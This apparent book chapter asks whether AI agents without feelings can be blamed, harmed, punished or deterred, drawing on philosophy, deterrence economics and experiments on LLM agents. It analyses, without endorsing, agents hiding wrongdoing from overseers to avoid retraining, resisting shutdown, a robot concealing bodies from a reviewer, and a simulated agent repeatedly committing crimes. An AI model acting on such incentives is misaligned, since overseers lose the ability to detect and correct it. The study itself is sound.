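People can understand why an experience matters without having had it. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters that another person is one. We can also see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, even though nobody knows what it is like for an octopus to suffer.

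Véliz anticipated such examples. She thinks we need some initial experience of pleasure and pain, but don't need to have felt every kind of pain. Semler admits that the people in the examples are all conscious, and that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, but thinks the other side must explain what that initial experience adds. A zombie standing on someone's foot would have a reason to move if it knew how much people hate pain and wanted to spare them what they hate. It would be missing something about pain, but it isn't obvious that this is what makes it wrong to stand on people's feet.

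Semler argues that a zombie could be morally responsible if it harmed someone, knew that this was wrong, could explain why, and offered to compensate the victim. This conclusion supports answerability, and perhaps some kinds of blame, but does not extend to punishment. Semler grants that some of our practices would be out of place, such as praise meant to make the agent happy, and leaves views that focus on retribution "largely untouched". Someone could therefore accept the argument for unfeeling moral agents and still agree with Sparrow that locking one up would be pointless.

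Sparrow himself could not accept both, because he thinks a being nobody could punish isn't responsible at all. This is probably too strong. A man who forgets his sister's birthday is responsible for forgetting it, but fining him would be absurd. Sparrow would presumably answer that the man deserves something milder.

### Deserving to feel guilty

Some philosophers think the forgetful brother deserves to feel guilty. Andreas Brekke Carlsson has defended the view that to be blameworthy is to deserve to feel guilty. Guilt is unpleasant, so on this view everyone who is blameworthy deserves to suffer at least a little, whether or not anybody blames or punishes them. A murderer would deserve to suffer much more than the brother, who deserves only a pang of guilt.

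This view has some attractions. It allows that a castaway who stole his dead shipmates' water is still blameworthy, although nobody is left to blame him. It also helps to explain why Watson thought that holding people accountable had to meet a standard of fairness that merely judging them did not, since the claim that a person deserves pain needs more justification than the claim that she behaved badly.

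If being blameworthy means deserving to feel guilty, then blameworthiness requires felt stakes. An agent that feels nothing cannot feel guilty, so it makes no sense to say that it deserves to. The capacity for pain would not be enough, because a robot that found electric shocks agonising but could not feel guilt would still not be blameworthy.

Engineers could build a mechanism that serves some of the functions of guilt. Champagne and Tonkens mention a proposal by the roboticist Ronald Arkin and a colleague to give military robots a numerical guilt value. If the value for some action passed a threshold, a built-in mechanism would reprimand the robot. Such a system might restrain a robot quite well, but someone who thinks that wrongdoers deserve guilt would say that it leaves out the pain of guilt, which is what they deserve.

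Psychopaths are a difficulty for this view. They show no sign of genuine guilt or remorse, and Véliz concludes that they cannot appreciate morality. Semler suggests that they may understand it well enough but be bad moral agents. Suppose Semler is right, and a psychopath who understands that murder is wrong kills someone for money. Those who think blameworthiness is deserved guilt must say either that he isn't blameworthy, which is hard to believe, or that he deserves to feel guilt even though he can't. If he can deserve guilt without being able to feel it, perhaps an unfeeling machine can too.

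Those who think accountability requires the capacity to suffer might accept that the psychopath isn't blameworthy but say the state may still imprison him to protect the public. As Dennett pointed out, the law applies to a murderer whether or not he feels remorse. But this reply limits how far their view supports the larger objection to holding AI systems accountable. The view may show that no unfeeling agent could be morally blameworthy, but it would not show that a court shouldn't take such an agent's money.

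### Whether punishment has to hurt

The mouth guard is a good example for whipping because the pain is the whole penalty. But a motorist who takes a sedative before opening the letter about her fine has still lost the money. A homeless man who breaks a window to spend the winter in a warm cell has still received a sentence, even though he wanted it.

Sparrow could say that these punishments failed. Fines and prison usually make people suffer, which is why courts use them, and occasional exceptions don't change that. With an unfeeling machine, every penalty would fail. Champagne and Tonkens similarly think that prison's restrictions on what a person can do matter only if the prisoner "yearns to see its projects fulfilled".

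Whether punishment requires suffering also depends on its purpose. Sparrow says in an endnote that retribution seems to require suffering, that deterrence also suggests such a requirement, and that reform may or may not require it. Confining a dangerous offender protects others even if the offender enjoys being confined. Deterrence may not require suffering either, since an agent might avoid a loss simply because it would keep the agent from achieving its goal. The claim that punishment must involve suffering is therefore strongest for retribution.

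Danaher's looser definition of punishment, as a harm or setback to interests, would allow an agent that feels nothing to be punished if it can be harmed. Suppose an AI agent without feelings has saved $50,000 for the computing time it needs to finish a long research project. A court finds that it has stolen data and takes the money as a penalty, which ends the project. Has the court harmed the agent?

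The comparative account of harm, the most common one, holds that an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The agent is certainly further from finishing its research, but that harms it only if things can go well or badly for the agent itself. Frost leaves an engine worse off when it cracks the block, and nobody thinks the engine has grounds for complaint. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for things to go well or badly for an agent.

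Hedonists think that only pleasure and pain count, so on their view the court has not harmed the agent. On a desire account, things go badly for someone when they don't get what they want, even if they never find out. A woman whose business partner secretly cheats her for thirty years has been harmed, because she wanted an honest partner. If Semler's functional account of desire is also right, the research agent wanted to finish its project, and the court has harmed it. Some theories tie desire to pleasure, and on those the agent never wanted anything. Semler objects that if getting what we want causes the pleasure, the pleasure must be separate from the wanting.

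Others hold that some things, such as knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. On this view, the agent has lost something good, because it has lost an achievement. Many philosophers would reply that only conscious beings can have a good of their own. But Semler notes a problem that Gwen Bradford has discussed. Anyone who accepts that some goods need not be experienced has to explain why an unconscious being couldn't have them.

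On another account, harm is a setback to an interest, and to have an interest is to have a stake in how something turns out. Danaher's wording fits this account well, but it doesn't settle the research agent's case. Butlin and Viebahn, writing about assertion, thought that interests probably required either consciousness or caring about something, and a defender of the research agent would say that it cared about its project. Finally, some philosophers define harm without a comparison, as putting someone in a bad condition such as pain, illness or disability. An unfeeling agent can't be in pain, but it could lose abilities that it needs.

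So under several serious accounts of harm, an unfeeling agent could be harmed if it has desires or interests in the functional sense. It is hard to keep these accounts from applying too widely. A chess program that loses its queen is further from its goal, but few people would call that a harm to the program. The research agent looks like a better candidate because its aim lasts for months and it makes plans, saves money and tries another way when something blocks it. There is no obvious point at which a goal becomes substantial enough for setbacks to it to count as harm.

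Sparrow's test of innocence is harder for the research agent to pass. If another agent had stolen the data, the court should return the $50,000, perhaps with interest. But it is much less clear that anyone would feel they had wronged the research agent, as they would if they had jailed an innocent woman for a year. Semler mentions the possibility of moral agents that have duties to others but are owed nothing in return. If the research agent were like that, taking its money by mistake would not be an injustice to it.

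This suggests that a loss can be a sanction even if it isn't felt, though it wouldn't satisfy retributivists. It would be more like suspending a licence than punishing someone for a crime.

### A company has no body to kick

Courts already punish companies, which cannot feel. A company can plead guilty, pay a fine and lose its licence to operate. The law professor John Coffee called his 1981 article on corporate punishment *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"*. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites it when noting that lawyers still argue about whether fines can adequately punish or deter companies. The paper also points out that present law treats an AI system as property, with no duties or direct liability of its own. Companies are therefore evidence that lawmakers could make AI systems liable, since they have already done so for one kind of entity that cannot feel.

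Whether a company can be morally responsible is a separate question. Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that it can, partly because a company can reach decisions that most of its members reject. Suppose a drug company's three directors decide by separate majority votes whether a medicine is safe and whether it works, and the company sells it only if both votes pass.

| | Safe? | Works? | Should the company sell it? |
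|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The company sells the medicine because it finds it safe and effective, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. If the medicine injures people, it is natural to say the company decided to sell it.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, describes three conditions that Pettit sets for responsibility, none of which involves feeling anything. The agent must face a choice in which it could do good or harm, have the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and have the control to choose between them. A chemicals company that dumps waste in a river to save money can meet all three through its policies, committees and votes.

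Those who think that punishment requires suffering can reply that a company is made up of people. According to Champagne and Tonkens, fining a company works only because it hurts the interests of its sentient members, for example by reducing the money they stand to make. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, make the same point about AI. When a court punishes a company, "somebody feels the sting", usually the shareholders, but nobody does when the target is a present-day AI agent. If a driverless car killed someone, infecting it with a virus to hold it responsible would seem to them about as useful as shooting arrows at the sky after a tornado.

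Some argue that companies and AI agents differ in more than whether they can suffer. A company is made of people and acts through them, so if everyone at a racist company gave up their racist beliefs, the company would change too. But if a racist programmer wrote a program to decide mortgage applications and later gave up those beliefs, the program would keep turning people down because of their race. A fine that hurts a company's shareholders also gives them a reason to demand better management, while an AI agent contains no people who could make that demand.

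The people hurt by a company's fine are often not to blame for the offence. Some shareholders bought their shares afterwards, and a heavy fine may put the cleaners out of work. Bhargava and Velasquez make this point themselves, and quote John Hasnas, who accepts that collective punishment deters but calls it unjust. If these people's suffering were what made the fine a punishment, the court would be punishing the innocent on purpose. It makes more sense to say that the company bears the penalty and that its members' losses are a side effect. Similarly, a father's jail sentence may make his children miserable, but their misery isn't what makes it a punishment.

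The loss from a fine can also be too small for a shareholder to feel. If a company with a billion shares is fined $10 million, the fine comes to one cent a share, and an investor with 200 shares loses two dollars. She will probably never notice, but the company still has $10 million less to spend on its plans. If punishment required a felt loss, the same fine would punish a company owned by one family but not one owned by millions of savers. A defender of that requirement could point to the managers, who may lose their bonuses and feel ashamed. That does happen sometimes, but in other cases the managers have already left for better jobs.

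If a court took money from an account that an AI agent used, the agent's operator would feel the loss. So if a company can be punished because the people connected to it would suffer, the same should be true of some AI agents. Bhargava and Velasquez could answer that a company's members are part of it, whereas an operator is not part of the agent. But most shareholders are outside the company in much the same way, since they own it while other people carry out its acts. The distinction would be even harder to draw for a company run by AI agents.

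Bhargava and Velasquez also reject the comparison for a reason unrelated to feeling. They doubt that companies are responsible for anything, because a company can do only what its members make it do. They compare its position to that of a man whose brain an evil neuroscientist has rewired. An AI agent acts by itself, so it would not have this excuse. Courtenage holds nearly the opposite view. He thinks machines are in the manipulated man's position, because their designers fixed the beliefs and desires from which they choose, while a company escapes this through its human members. He allows that a machine with a loose enough design might be free enough to be responsible.

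If either of them is right, the company example supports the case for AI agents less than it first appears to. But neither objection supports the idea that responsibility requires suffering. Bhargava and Velasquez leave open whether anyone should hold AI agents responsible, and say that people who think so would do better to argue for it directly.

Companies are a strong counterexample to the claim that only things that feel can be accountable. Banks have to explain themselves to regulators, pay for what they did and change how they work, and it would be strange to say that nobody has held them to account. Companies are a much weaker counterexample for retribution. Danaher recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis, fining or dissolving the banks did not satisfy the public, and many people wanted individual bankers to suffer. The families of the surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example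 would probably feel the same if a robot were fined.

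## How the threat of loss changes conduct, and when it cannot

Fining a bank may not satisfy people who want a culprit to suffer, but it can deter other banks from doing the same thing. A threat works through what an agent expects to lose, so it might work on an agent that would feel nothing when the loss came. The threat of a fine can fail to deter someone who owns nothing, even if that person feels a great deal.

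### Gains, risks and empty pockets

Jeremy Bentham, in a passage that Devlin quotes, wrote that the profit of an offence pushes a person towards it, the pain of the punishment holds him back, and the stronger force wins. The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), built a theory on the same idea without giving pain any special role. He assumes that people commit an offence if it offers them more expected utility than they could get by using their time and resources in other ways. Criminals may therefore have the same motives as other people but stand to gain or lose different amounts. Becker converts each punishment into the sum of money that would be equally bad for the offender to lose. For a prison sentence, that sum is the prisoner's lost earnings plus whatever value he puts on his freedom.

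The rule is simple for an agent that cares only about how much money it will have on average. It offends when

g > p × S

where g is its gain, p is the chance that it suffers the penalty, and S is the size of the penalty. Suppose an agent could make $10,000 by selling a client's data, with a 10% chance of a $200,000 penalty. Its expected loss is $20,000, so it leaves the data alone.

But nobody can collect $200,000 from an agent that doesn't have it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as though it were $30,000. If A is what the agent has to lose, it offends when

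g > p × min(S, A)

where min(S, A) means whichever of the two is smaller.

| What the agent has to lose | Expected loss | Does it sell the data for $10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 or more | $20,000 | No |
| $50,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Nothing | $0 | Yes |

Raising the penalty to $2 million would not change the agent's decision in the last two rows. An agent with $50,000 would hold back if the chance of a penalty rose to 20%, but even a certain penalty would not deter an agent with nothing. The court could also confiscate the $10,000 the agent made from the sale, but with a 10% chance of a penalty, this would add only $1,000 to the expected loss.

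Becker noticed that a government can save money on police and courts by catching few offenders and punishing them harshly. He thinks this may explain the severe punishments of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when offenders were unlikely to be caught. The strategy depends on offenders having a lot to lose. If they have little, the government has to catch more of them. Catching offenders might be easier when they are AI agents rather than people, because operators can log every command an agent runs, although someone still has to review the logs.

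Shavell was writing mainly about accidents. An electric company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, because it can lose only the $100 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence of this effect in studies of environmental liability.

The choice of liability rule can partly make up for a lack of assets. Suppose an agent with $30,000 could cause an accident that costs its victims $100,000, and a $2,000 safety check would cut the risk from 10% to 5%. The check is worth making because it prevents $5,000 of expected harm. If the agent has to pay for every accident it causes, the check saves it only 5% of $30,000, or $1,500, so it skips the check. If it has to pay only for accidents that happen after it skipped the check, making the check removes a 10% risk of losing $30,000, which is worth $3,000, so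 it makes the check. But Shavell shows that agents with few enough assets will take no care under either rule.

He also discusses compulsory insurance, minimum assets, liability for employers, and prison. If an insurer can't see how careful its customers are, full insurance removes their reason to be careful. Prison can deter people who have no money, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that sanctions work through an actor's body, assets and feelings, and that an AI agent has none of these in the conventional sense. If that is right, AI agents belong in the last row of the table unless somebody gives them assets, as some writers propose.

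### Losing a trading partner

An agent with no assets may still have business to lose. Suppose two agents trade every month, and each can deliver what it promised or cheat. In any month, each earns 3 if both deliver and 1 if both cheat. An agent that cheats a partner who delivers earns 5. Suppose each agent will cheat forever once the other has cheated, a policy economists call a grim trigger.

Let δ be the chance, after each month, that the two will meet again with the record of their dealings intact. An agent that always delivers expects 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). An agent that cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later month, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Delivering is at least as good when

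δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The top of the fraction is what an agent gains by cheating once, and the bottom is the difference between what it gets by cheating a trusting partner and what it gets when stuck with a hostile one. Honesty is worth 15 and cheating 9 when δ is 0.8, but honesty falls to 3.75 and cheating to 5.25 when δ is 0.2.

Deterrence depends as much on whether agents recognise each other as on whether they meet again. If they have a 90% chance of trading again but only a 50% chance of recognising each other, δ falls to 0.45 and an agent does better by cheating. An agent that can return under a new name may therefore lose little if a partner retaliates.

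In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson applies a condition of the same form to an AI far stronger than any government. The AI has the goal of making paperclips, places no value on people, and needs the zinc they produce. It can seize all the zinc now, after which people will produce less, or take a moderate share every year. If it is patient enough, it takes the yearly share. Thompson expects a digital mind to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He also warns that engineers who try to make AIs safer by building them to care only about the short term might produce ones that seize everything at once.

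Backups might give an AI more reason to protect its relationships, although Dennett thought they made robots too invulnerable to promise anything. But a backup only lets an agent run ten years from now, without giving it any goals for that time. An agent whose only goal is to finish today's job has no use for a good reputation next year.

### Threatening a goal

Thompson models a paperclip-making AI that needs zinc and has no use for money except to buy it. In the simplest version of his model, people are still strong enough to punish theft, and the penalties include fines, limits on electricity and computing power, and loss of internet access. The AI buys zinc rather than stealing it if punishment would leave it worse off than paying. But people will punish it only if doing so leaves them better off than tolerating the theft. A company that runs its whole warehouse through one agent might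 lose more by shutting it off for a week than the agent stole.

We can restate the deterrence rule for an agent like this by measuring gains and losses as chances of achieving its goal. For example, an agent whose only aim is to win a particular contract for its client might have a 60% chance if it bids honestly. If it steals a rival's bid, it has an 80% chance if the organisers don't find out, but they will disqualify it if they do. When the risk of discovery is 50%, stealing gives it a 40% chance of winning, so it bids honestly, but when the risk is 10%, stealing gives it a 72% chance, so it steals.

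Now suppose the agent's chance of succeeding honestly was only 5%. Even with a 90% risk of discovery, stealing gives it an 8% chance, so it steals. This agent is judgment-proof in a sense unrelated to money, because it would almost certainly have failed anyway and disqualification takes almost nothing from it. An AI agent stuck on an impossible task may therefore be unusually hard to deter.

For the threat to work, the sanction has to come while it can still block the agent's goal. If the organisers discover the theft after signing the contract and can't cancel the contract, disqualification comes too late. Banning the agent from future tenders would matter only if it wanted to win those too. The agent also has to know about the threat before it acts and take it into account when planning. A thermostat has something like a goal, but nobody can deter it, because it doesn't consider what will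 happen to it later.

None of this requires the agent to feel anything. Fear may help people take a threat seriously, but an agent that compares 40% with 60% doesn't need it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a similar point against the view that penalties work only by causing fear or pain. It describes AI agents as goal-oriented, meaning that they behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular results, and says that they "want" things only in a behaviourist sense.

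### Whether AI agents want the right things

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the law professor Noam Kolt doubts that ordinary penalties would give AI agents the right incentives. He argues that agents don't explicitly value money or personal freedom by default, so it is unclear how fines or confinement could deter them. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize" and think a penalty can deter a robot only if the robot's algorithm includes the penalty's cost.

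This is a good reason not to expect a fine to work on software just because it works on people. But an agent can have a reason to avoid a fine without valuing money for its own sake. The agent bidding for the contract would care about losing $5,000 if it needed the money to prepare its bid, but not if it had no use for the money. A legislature can set one scale of fines for everybody because nearly everyone wants money for something. Anyone who wanted to deter AI agents would have to know each one's goal and what it needed to achieve it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) suggests, from experiments in a simulated town, that deterrence may depend more on the goal an agent has been given than on what happens to it.

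Engineers could make AI agents value money and freedom, but Kolt thinks this could backfire. Someone who asks an agent to book her a flight doesn't want it thinking about its own money, and an agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. Engineers would be deliberately creating conflicts of interest between people and those who act for them, which the law of agency exists partly to manage.

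He also thinks penalties often address the wrong problem. Human agents tend to cause harm because they put their own interests first, while AI agents often cause harm because they can't do the job. No threat will help an agent that can't tell a test database from a live one. But incompetence and carelessness are hard to separate. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data could have checked what was on the storage first. A main purpose of liability is to make people check, and an agent that considered the consequences of mistakes when planning might have checked too.

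In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) lists sanctions designed for software, such as disabling an agent, confiscating its assets, and modifying or destroying it. He finds it unclear whether these would deter an agent, and developers may not want to build in sanctions that could cost them money. He sees more hope in the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's "internal point of view", in which people use rules as standards for judging their own conduct and not just as predictions of when they will be punished. An agent like this would obey the law even when it was sure nobody would find out, a case in which no penalty is large enough to deter an agent that obeys only out of self-interest.

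Kolt admits that nobody knows whether engineers can build such an agent, or how they would distinguish it from one that behaves well only when watched. If they succeeded, the agent would be more reliable than a deterred one, and there would be less need for it to have something to lose.

### Deterring, disabling and reforming

Incapacitation and reform are responses to wrongdoing that don't work by threat. Incapacitation prevents people from offending. Becker notes that replacing fines with prison reduces crime at least for a while, because people can't commit most offences while locked up. Reform changes the offender so that she no longer wants to offend or no longer makes the same mistake.

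If a bank cuts off an AI agent that has been making fraudulent payments, the agent can't make any more, whether or not it knew the rule. The cut-off also deters other agents if they learn of it and need their own accounts. Reforming the agent would take a further step, such as retraining it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) lists deterrence and reform among the purposes of sanctioning AI systems and suggests that reform may be the most important.

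Zając's *Punishing Robots* uses these distinctions to answer Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons. Switching a robot off incapacitates it, and reprogramming or retraining it reforms it. Zając argues that commanders can also deter an unfeeling robot by threatening its goals.

Zając imagines a robot ordered to clear a house of armed fighters. If the order forbids killing any unarmed person, a robot that understands it will never kill one, because doing so would fail the mission. Zając calls this prevention, and thinks it better than anything an army can get from human soldiers. If the order allows up to three such deaths, the robot will still try to avoid them, since each one leaves it with fewer options later. In another version, if any unarmed person dies, there is a 90% chance that a reviewer will declare the mission a failure. Killing an unarmed person then leaves the robot with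 at most a 10% chance of success, so it will do so only if it estimates that its chance would otherwise be below 10%.

Zając points out a weakness in the order that allows three deaths. Suppose the house has four rooms with three civilians in each, and the robot clears three rooms without killing any of them. It can now throw grenades into the last room and still succeed. Like the bidder with a 5% chance, it has nothing left to lose, so Zając concludes that a human should update the robot's orders during the mission. The order with the 90% penalty has a different weakness, which is that it gives the robot a reason to hide bodies from the reviewer who decides whether the mission succeeded.

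These orders differ from ordinary threats because the commander decides what the robot wants. A judge who threatens a thief with prison has to work with whatever the thief already cares about. Only people who control an agent's goals can therefore use Zając's method. It would not help a stranger whom the agent might cheat.

Zając concedes that a robot without feelings can't suffer retribution, but he thinks this matters little if punishment can still achieve its other aims. Countries have often given up retribution for something they valued more, as when the Allies granted Emperor Hirohito immunity after the Second World War. Sparrow could reply that giving up a punishment someone deserves is different from having nobody who could deserve it.

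### Whether retraining is a sanction or a repair

The philosopher Zac Cogley thinks there would be reasons to punish a robot even if it couldn't suffer. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, he imagines future military robots with "machine guilt", a state that represents what the robot did wrong and how serious it was, and causes the robot to revise how it judges its options. He argues that guilt in people serves partly to correct errors, and that a machine's guilt could do the same without the unpleasant feeling.

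The usual reasons for punishing people include deterring others, restoring trust, condemning the act, and teaching the offender. Cogley argues that each also applies to such a robot, to the extent that it applies to people. He accepts that punishment may by definition require harm, so he uses "punishment*" for disabling or destroying a robot in a way that condemns what it did. He thinks that if our only objection is that this doesn't hurt the robot enough, we should question our reasons for hurting people.

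He asks why anyone would punish* the robot when its designers could have it revise itself as soon as somebody told it that it had done wrong. He allows that robots might be built this way, and says the choice depends on how closely we want to copy what we do to people.

When engineers retrain an AI agent after it has caused harm, it isn't obvious whether they have punished it or only repaired it. Suppose a pharmacy's AI agent misreads a prescription and gives a patient the wrong dose. Its developers retrain it, but they would have done the same if they had found the fault in a test before anyone was hurt. They are responding to the fault that the injury revealed, much as a carmaker recalls cars with bad brakes to fix them, not to punish them.

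Retraining also need not involve any loss for the agent. If the agent was trying to fill prescriptions correctly, retraining helps it do that. But if it was overselling painkillers to increase the pharmacy's profits, and the developers removed that aim, the retraining set back one of its goals. That is a functional loss, and if the developers imposed it in response to the overselling, it starts to look like a sanction. Afterwards, though, the agent would have no goal that the retraining had set back. A thief who becomes honest in prison may also be glad of the change, but he has still spent three years in a cell. If a pill could have made him honest in an afternoon, many people would say he had been treated rather than punished.

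Retraining could also deter an agent that wanted to keep its present goals and knew that overselling would lead to retraining. But that agent would have a reason to hide its overselling from the people who might retrain it, and Kolt has a similar worry about agents that value their freedom. In hospitals, too, a nurse who expects punishment for every mistake may stop reporting them. Developers who want to find and fix faults have good reason to prefer an agent that doesn't mind being retrained, even though they can't then deter it with the threat of retraining.

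Repairing an AI agent requires someone who can change it and wants to. A fraudster who runs an agent to cheat people doesn't want to make it honest, and his victims can't retrain it. But they can refuse to deal with it or demand a deposit first.

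## How current AI agents respond to threatened losses

### Fines in a simulated town

In November 2026, David Hyland-Wood and two colleagues at CoordX published an experiment in punishing AI agents. They had rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town where ten agents can work, talk, vote and make laws, but can also rob, punch or intimidate one another and burn down buildings. In Emergence AI's original version, the town had a constitution and a police station, but nobody enforced the rules. When all ten agents ran on Grok, they all died within four days. Judging from the logs, they probably ran out of energy and did not kill one another.

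*Guardrails Between Agents* describes four studies of the rebuilt town, totaling 79 runs. The researchers registered their hypotheses before each study and used only Grok agents, because Grok had produced the most violent of the original towns. In the studies of punishment, an agent that intimidated another gained 80 points of Influence, a score that raised its pay, and lost 210 points if someone proved a report against it.

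Study 2 hardly tested the threat, because victims had to walk to the police station to report a crime and seldom did. The towns with sanctions had more crime than the towns without them. In Study 3, victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere. In five runs, reports were proven about as often as police in New South Wales clear such crimes. In five others, a signed record of every action determined whether a report was proven. The record raised the share of proven reports from 42% to 92%. Crimes fell from 154 to 118, and four of the five pairs of runs had fewer crimes with the record.

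Sanctions did little to change the behavior of the agents that received them. In Study 3, one agent, Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The sanctioned agent offended again after 49 of the 57 sanctions, and seven of the other eight sanctions came just before the run ended. The median time to the next offense was one game hour, or one turn.

Anchor's profile instructed it to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations", and in its reasoning Anchor treated being reported as more conflict. The sanction didn't deter Anchor because it only took away Influence, which Anchor had no particular instruction to collect, while the report gave it more of the conflict it was instructed to create.

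The penalty was also too small to deter an agent that did care about Influence. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so even with near-certain proof the expected loss was about 69 points (a third of 210), less than the gain of 80. Even if every report had been proven, agents would have had to report more than 38% of intimidation under the deterrence rule for its expected loss to exceed its gain. In the runs that relied on witnesses, where about half of such reports succeeded, they would have had to report about 78%. Study 3 is therefore weak evidence that AI agents ignore sanctions, since an agent that weighed the expected loss against the gain would also have kept offending.

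The other nine agents behaved differently, committing 28 crimes in the runs that relied on witnesses and 11 in the runs with the signed record. They received only three sanctions in total, so most can't have learned from being punished. But the prompt in the runs with the record said that "a reported crime is always proven", while the other prompt said only that it might be. That wording alone may explain the difference in crimes. The researchers also note that results varied a lot between runs with identical rules, and that they had designed the record-keeping system they were testing, although they published the code and every run.

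An AI agent might change its conduct under a threat for at least three reasons. It may be imitating how people in its training text respond to threats, in which case it may have no stake at all. It may be pursuing a goal that the loss would set back, which is a functional stake. Or it may be concerned about what happens to itself, regardless of the effect on its work. Anchor's persistence fits the pursuit of an assigned goal. The restraint of the other nine agents fits imitation of people who behave when they expect to be caught, but the agents may also have calculated the risk and overestimated how often victims would report them.

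### Threats and bribes in a prompt

The simplest experiment is to promise a model money. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a table. Each model tried each task 20 times under each version of the prompt. Average accuracy was 68.1% when the researchers told the models there was no pay and 68.6% when they promised 50 cents per correct answer. Telling the models they were human participants didn't help either.

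A reasoning model can think for longer about one question than another, so Belotti and colleagues go too far when they conclude that language models always exert maximum effort because their architecture fixes how much computation they do. But the models in their experiment had little room to try harder, because the researchers had set reasoning to "high" and capped each answer at 2,048 tokens (pieces of words). The models also got every addition problem right without being paid.

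This result is slight evidence against imitation, because people in text generally try harder for money. It is weaker evidence about goals, because a model with no bank account has no use for 50 cents and no reason to expect payment, so a sensible goal-pursuing agent would ignore the offer too.

Threats have more visible effects, but not always useful ones. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports significant improvements in 176 of 3,390 responses, or 5.2%, and worse results in about a third of the conditions. Some of the improvements were in length and style, including a rise of up to 1,336% in formal language. An agent trying to escape a penalty would work on whatever the penalty depended on, so longer and more formal responses look more like an imitation of a nervous employee. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that putting a fixed emotional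 phrase before a question usually changed average accuracy only slightly.

Threats and rewards may affect what models choose more than how well they perform. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When a prompt promised $1,000 for a task or threatened punishment, the models rated themselves as more motivated to do it and chose it over another task more often. Their performance improved only in some cases. Discouragement affected performance more reliably. Models told that a task was meaningless, or that there was "no point in trying hard", put in less effort and gave shorter, worse answers.

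The discouraged models may have been obedient, since "no point in trying hard" is close to an instruction. The preference for tasks that carry a threat is harder to interpret. An agent has a reason to avoid a task if it would be punished for trying and failing, but a reason to choose it if it would be punished for leaving it undone. A model that chose the threatened task in both cases would be responding to the urgency of the language rather than to the penalty.

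### Punishment by other agents

In a public goods game, each player decides how many tokens to keep and how many to put in a common pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally. In a typical version with four players, each player receives 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot. The contributor gets back only 0.4, but the group receives 1.6. People usually start out fairly generous and give less as the rounds go on. If they can pay to take tokens away from one another, contributions tend not to decline.

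AI agents playing the game don't seem to follow this pattern. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares simulated players with human ones. The chance to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by roughly 12 tokens, but slightly lowered the AI agents' contributions. Agents that contributed more also received more punishment, so the punishment gave them no reason to contribute.

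The agents hardly retaliated. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it handed out in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12 for models of every size. In the simulated town, by contrast, offenders in Study 3 committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. Anchor, which had instructions to cause conflict, committed most of the crime there, so retaliation may depend more on an agent's role than on whether it has suffered a loss.

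These results fit poorly with the imitation explanation. Many articles and textbooks describe punishment in public goods games, so a model that imitates human behaviour from text might be expected to reproduce it. A defender could reply that models are better at imitating how people talk about punishment than how players act when they lose tokens.

Reasoning seems to make models less cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), reasoning models often stayed out of an institution that could sanction its members and free-rode on others' contributions, while some non-reasoning models joined and cooperated. A player earns the most in any single round by keeping its tokens, so the free-riders look more like agents pursuing points than like imitators of human players. If so, they are pursuing points shortsightedly, because cooperating under the threat of sanctions can earn everyone more over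 many rounds.

Larger penalties do sometimes deter AI agents. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) studied a population of agents that were assigned strategies, such as defecting, but could later switch. When the model decided how severe punishments should be, defectors took over by the second iteration. When the researchers set the penalties high enough, the agents switched to cooperation. *Guardrails Between Agents* mentions the experiment *Law in Silico*, in which agents committed fewer simulated crimes in single decisions when they believed the punishment was more severe. Agents in these studies could read the penalty and compare it with the gain, which is all that pursuing a goal requires. But a prompt that emphasises severe punishment may also hint at what the researchers want to see.

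### Trading points for pain

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) borrowed a method from animal research. A hermit crab that gives up a good shell only after a strong electric shock seems to be weighing the shock against the shell. The researchers asked nine models to choose 1, 2 or 3 and get the highest score they could, with the number chosen as the score. They said that choosing 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain", at an intensity from 1 to 10. Without the pain, every model chose 3 every time.

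Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly took the three points when the pain was mild and gave up a point to avoid pain above some threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even slight pain. When the researchers described the pain in words instead of numbers, Command R+ again avoided it as it got worse, but went back to taking the points when it was "excruciating".

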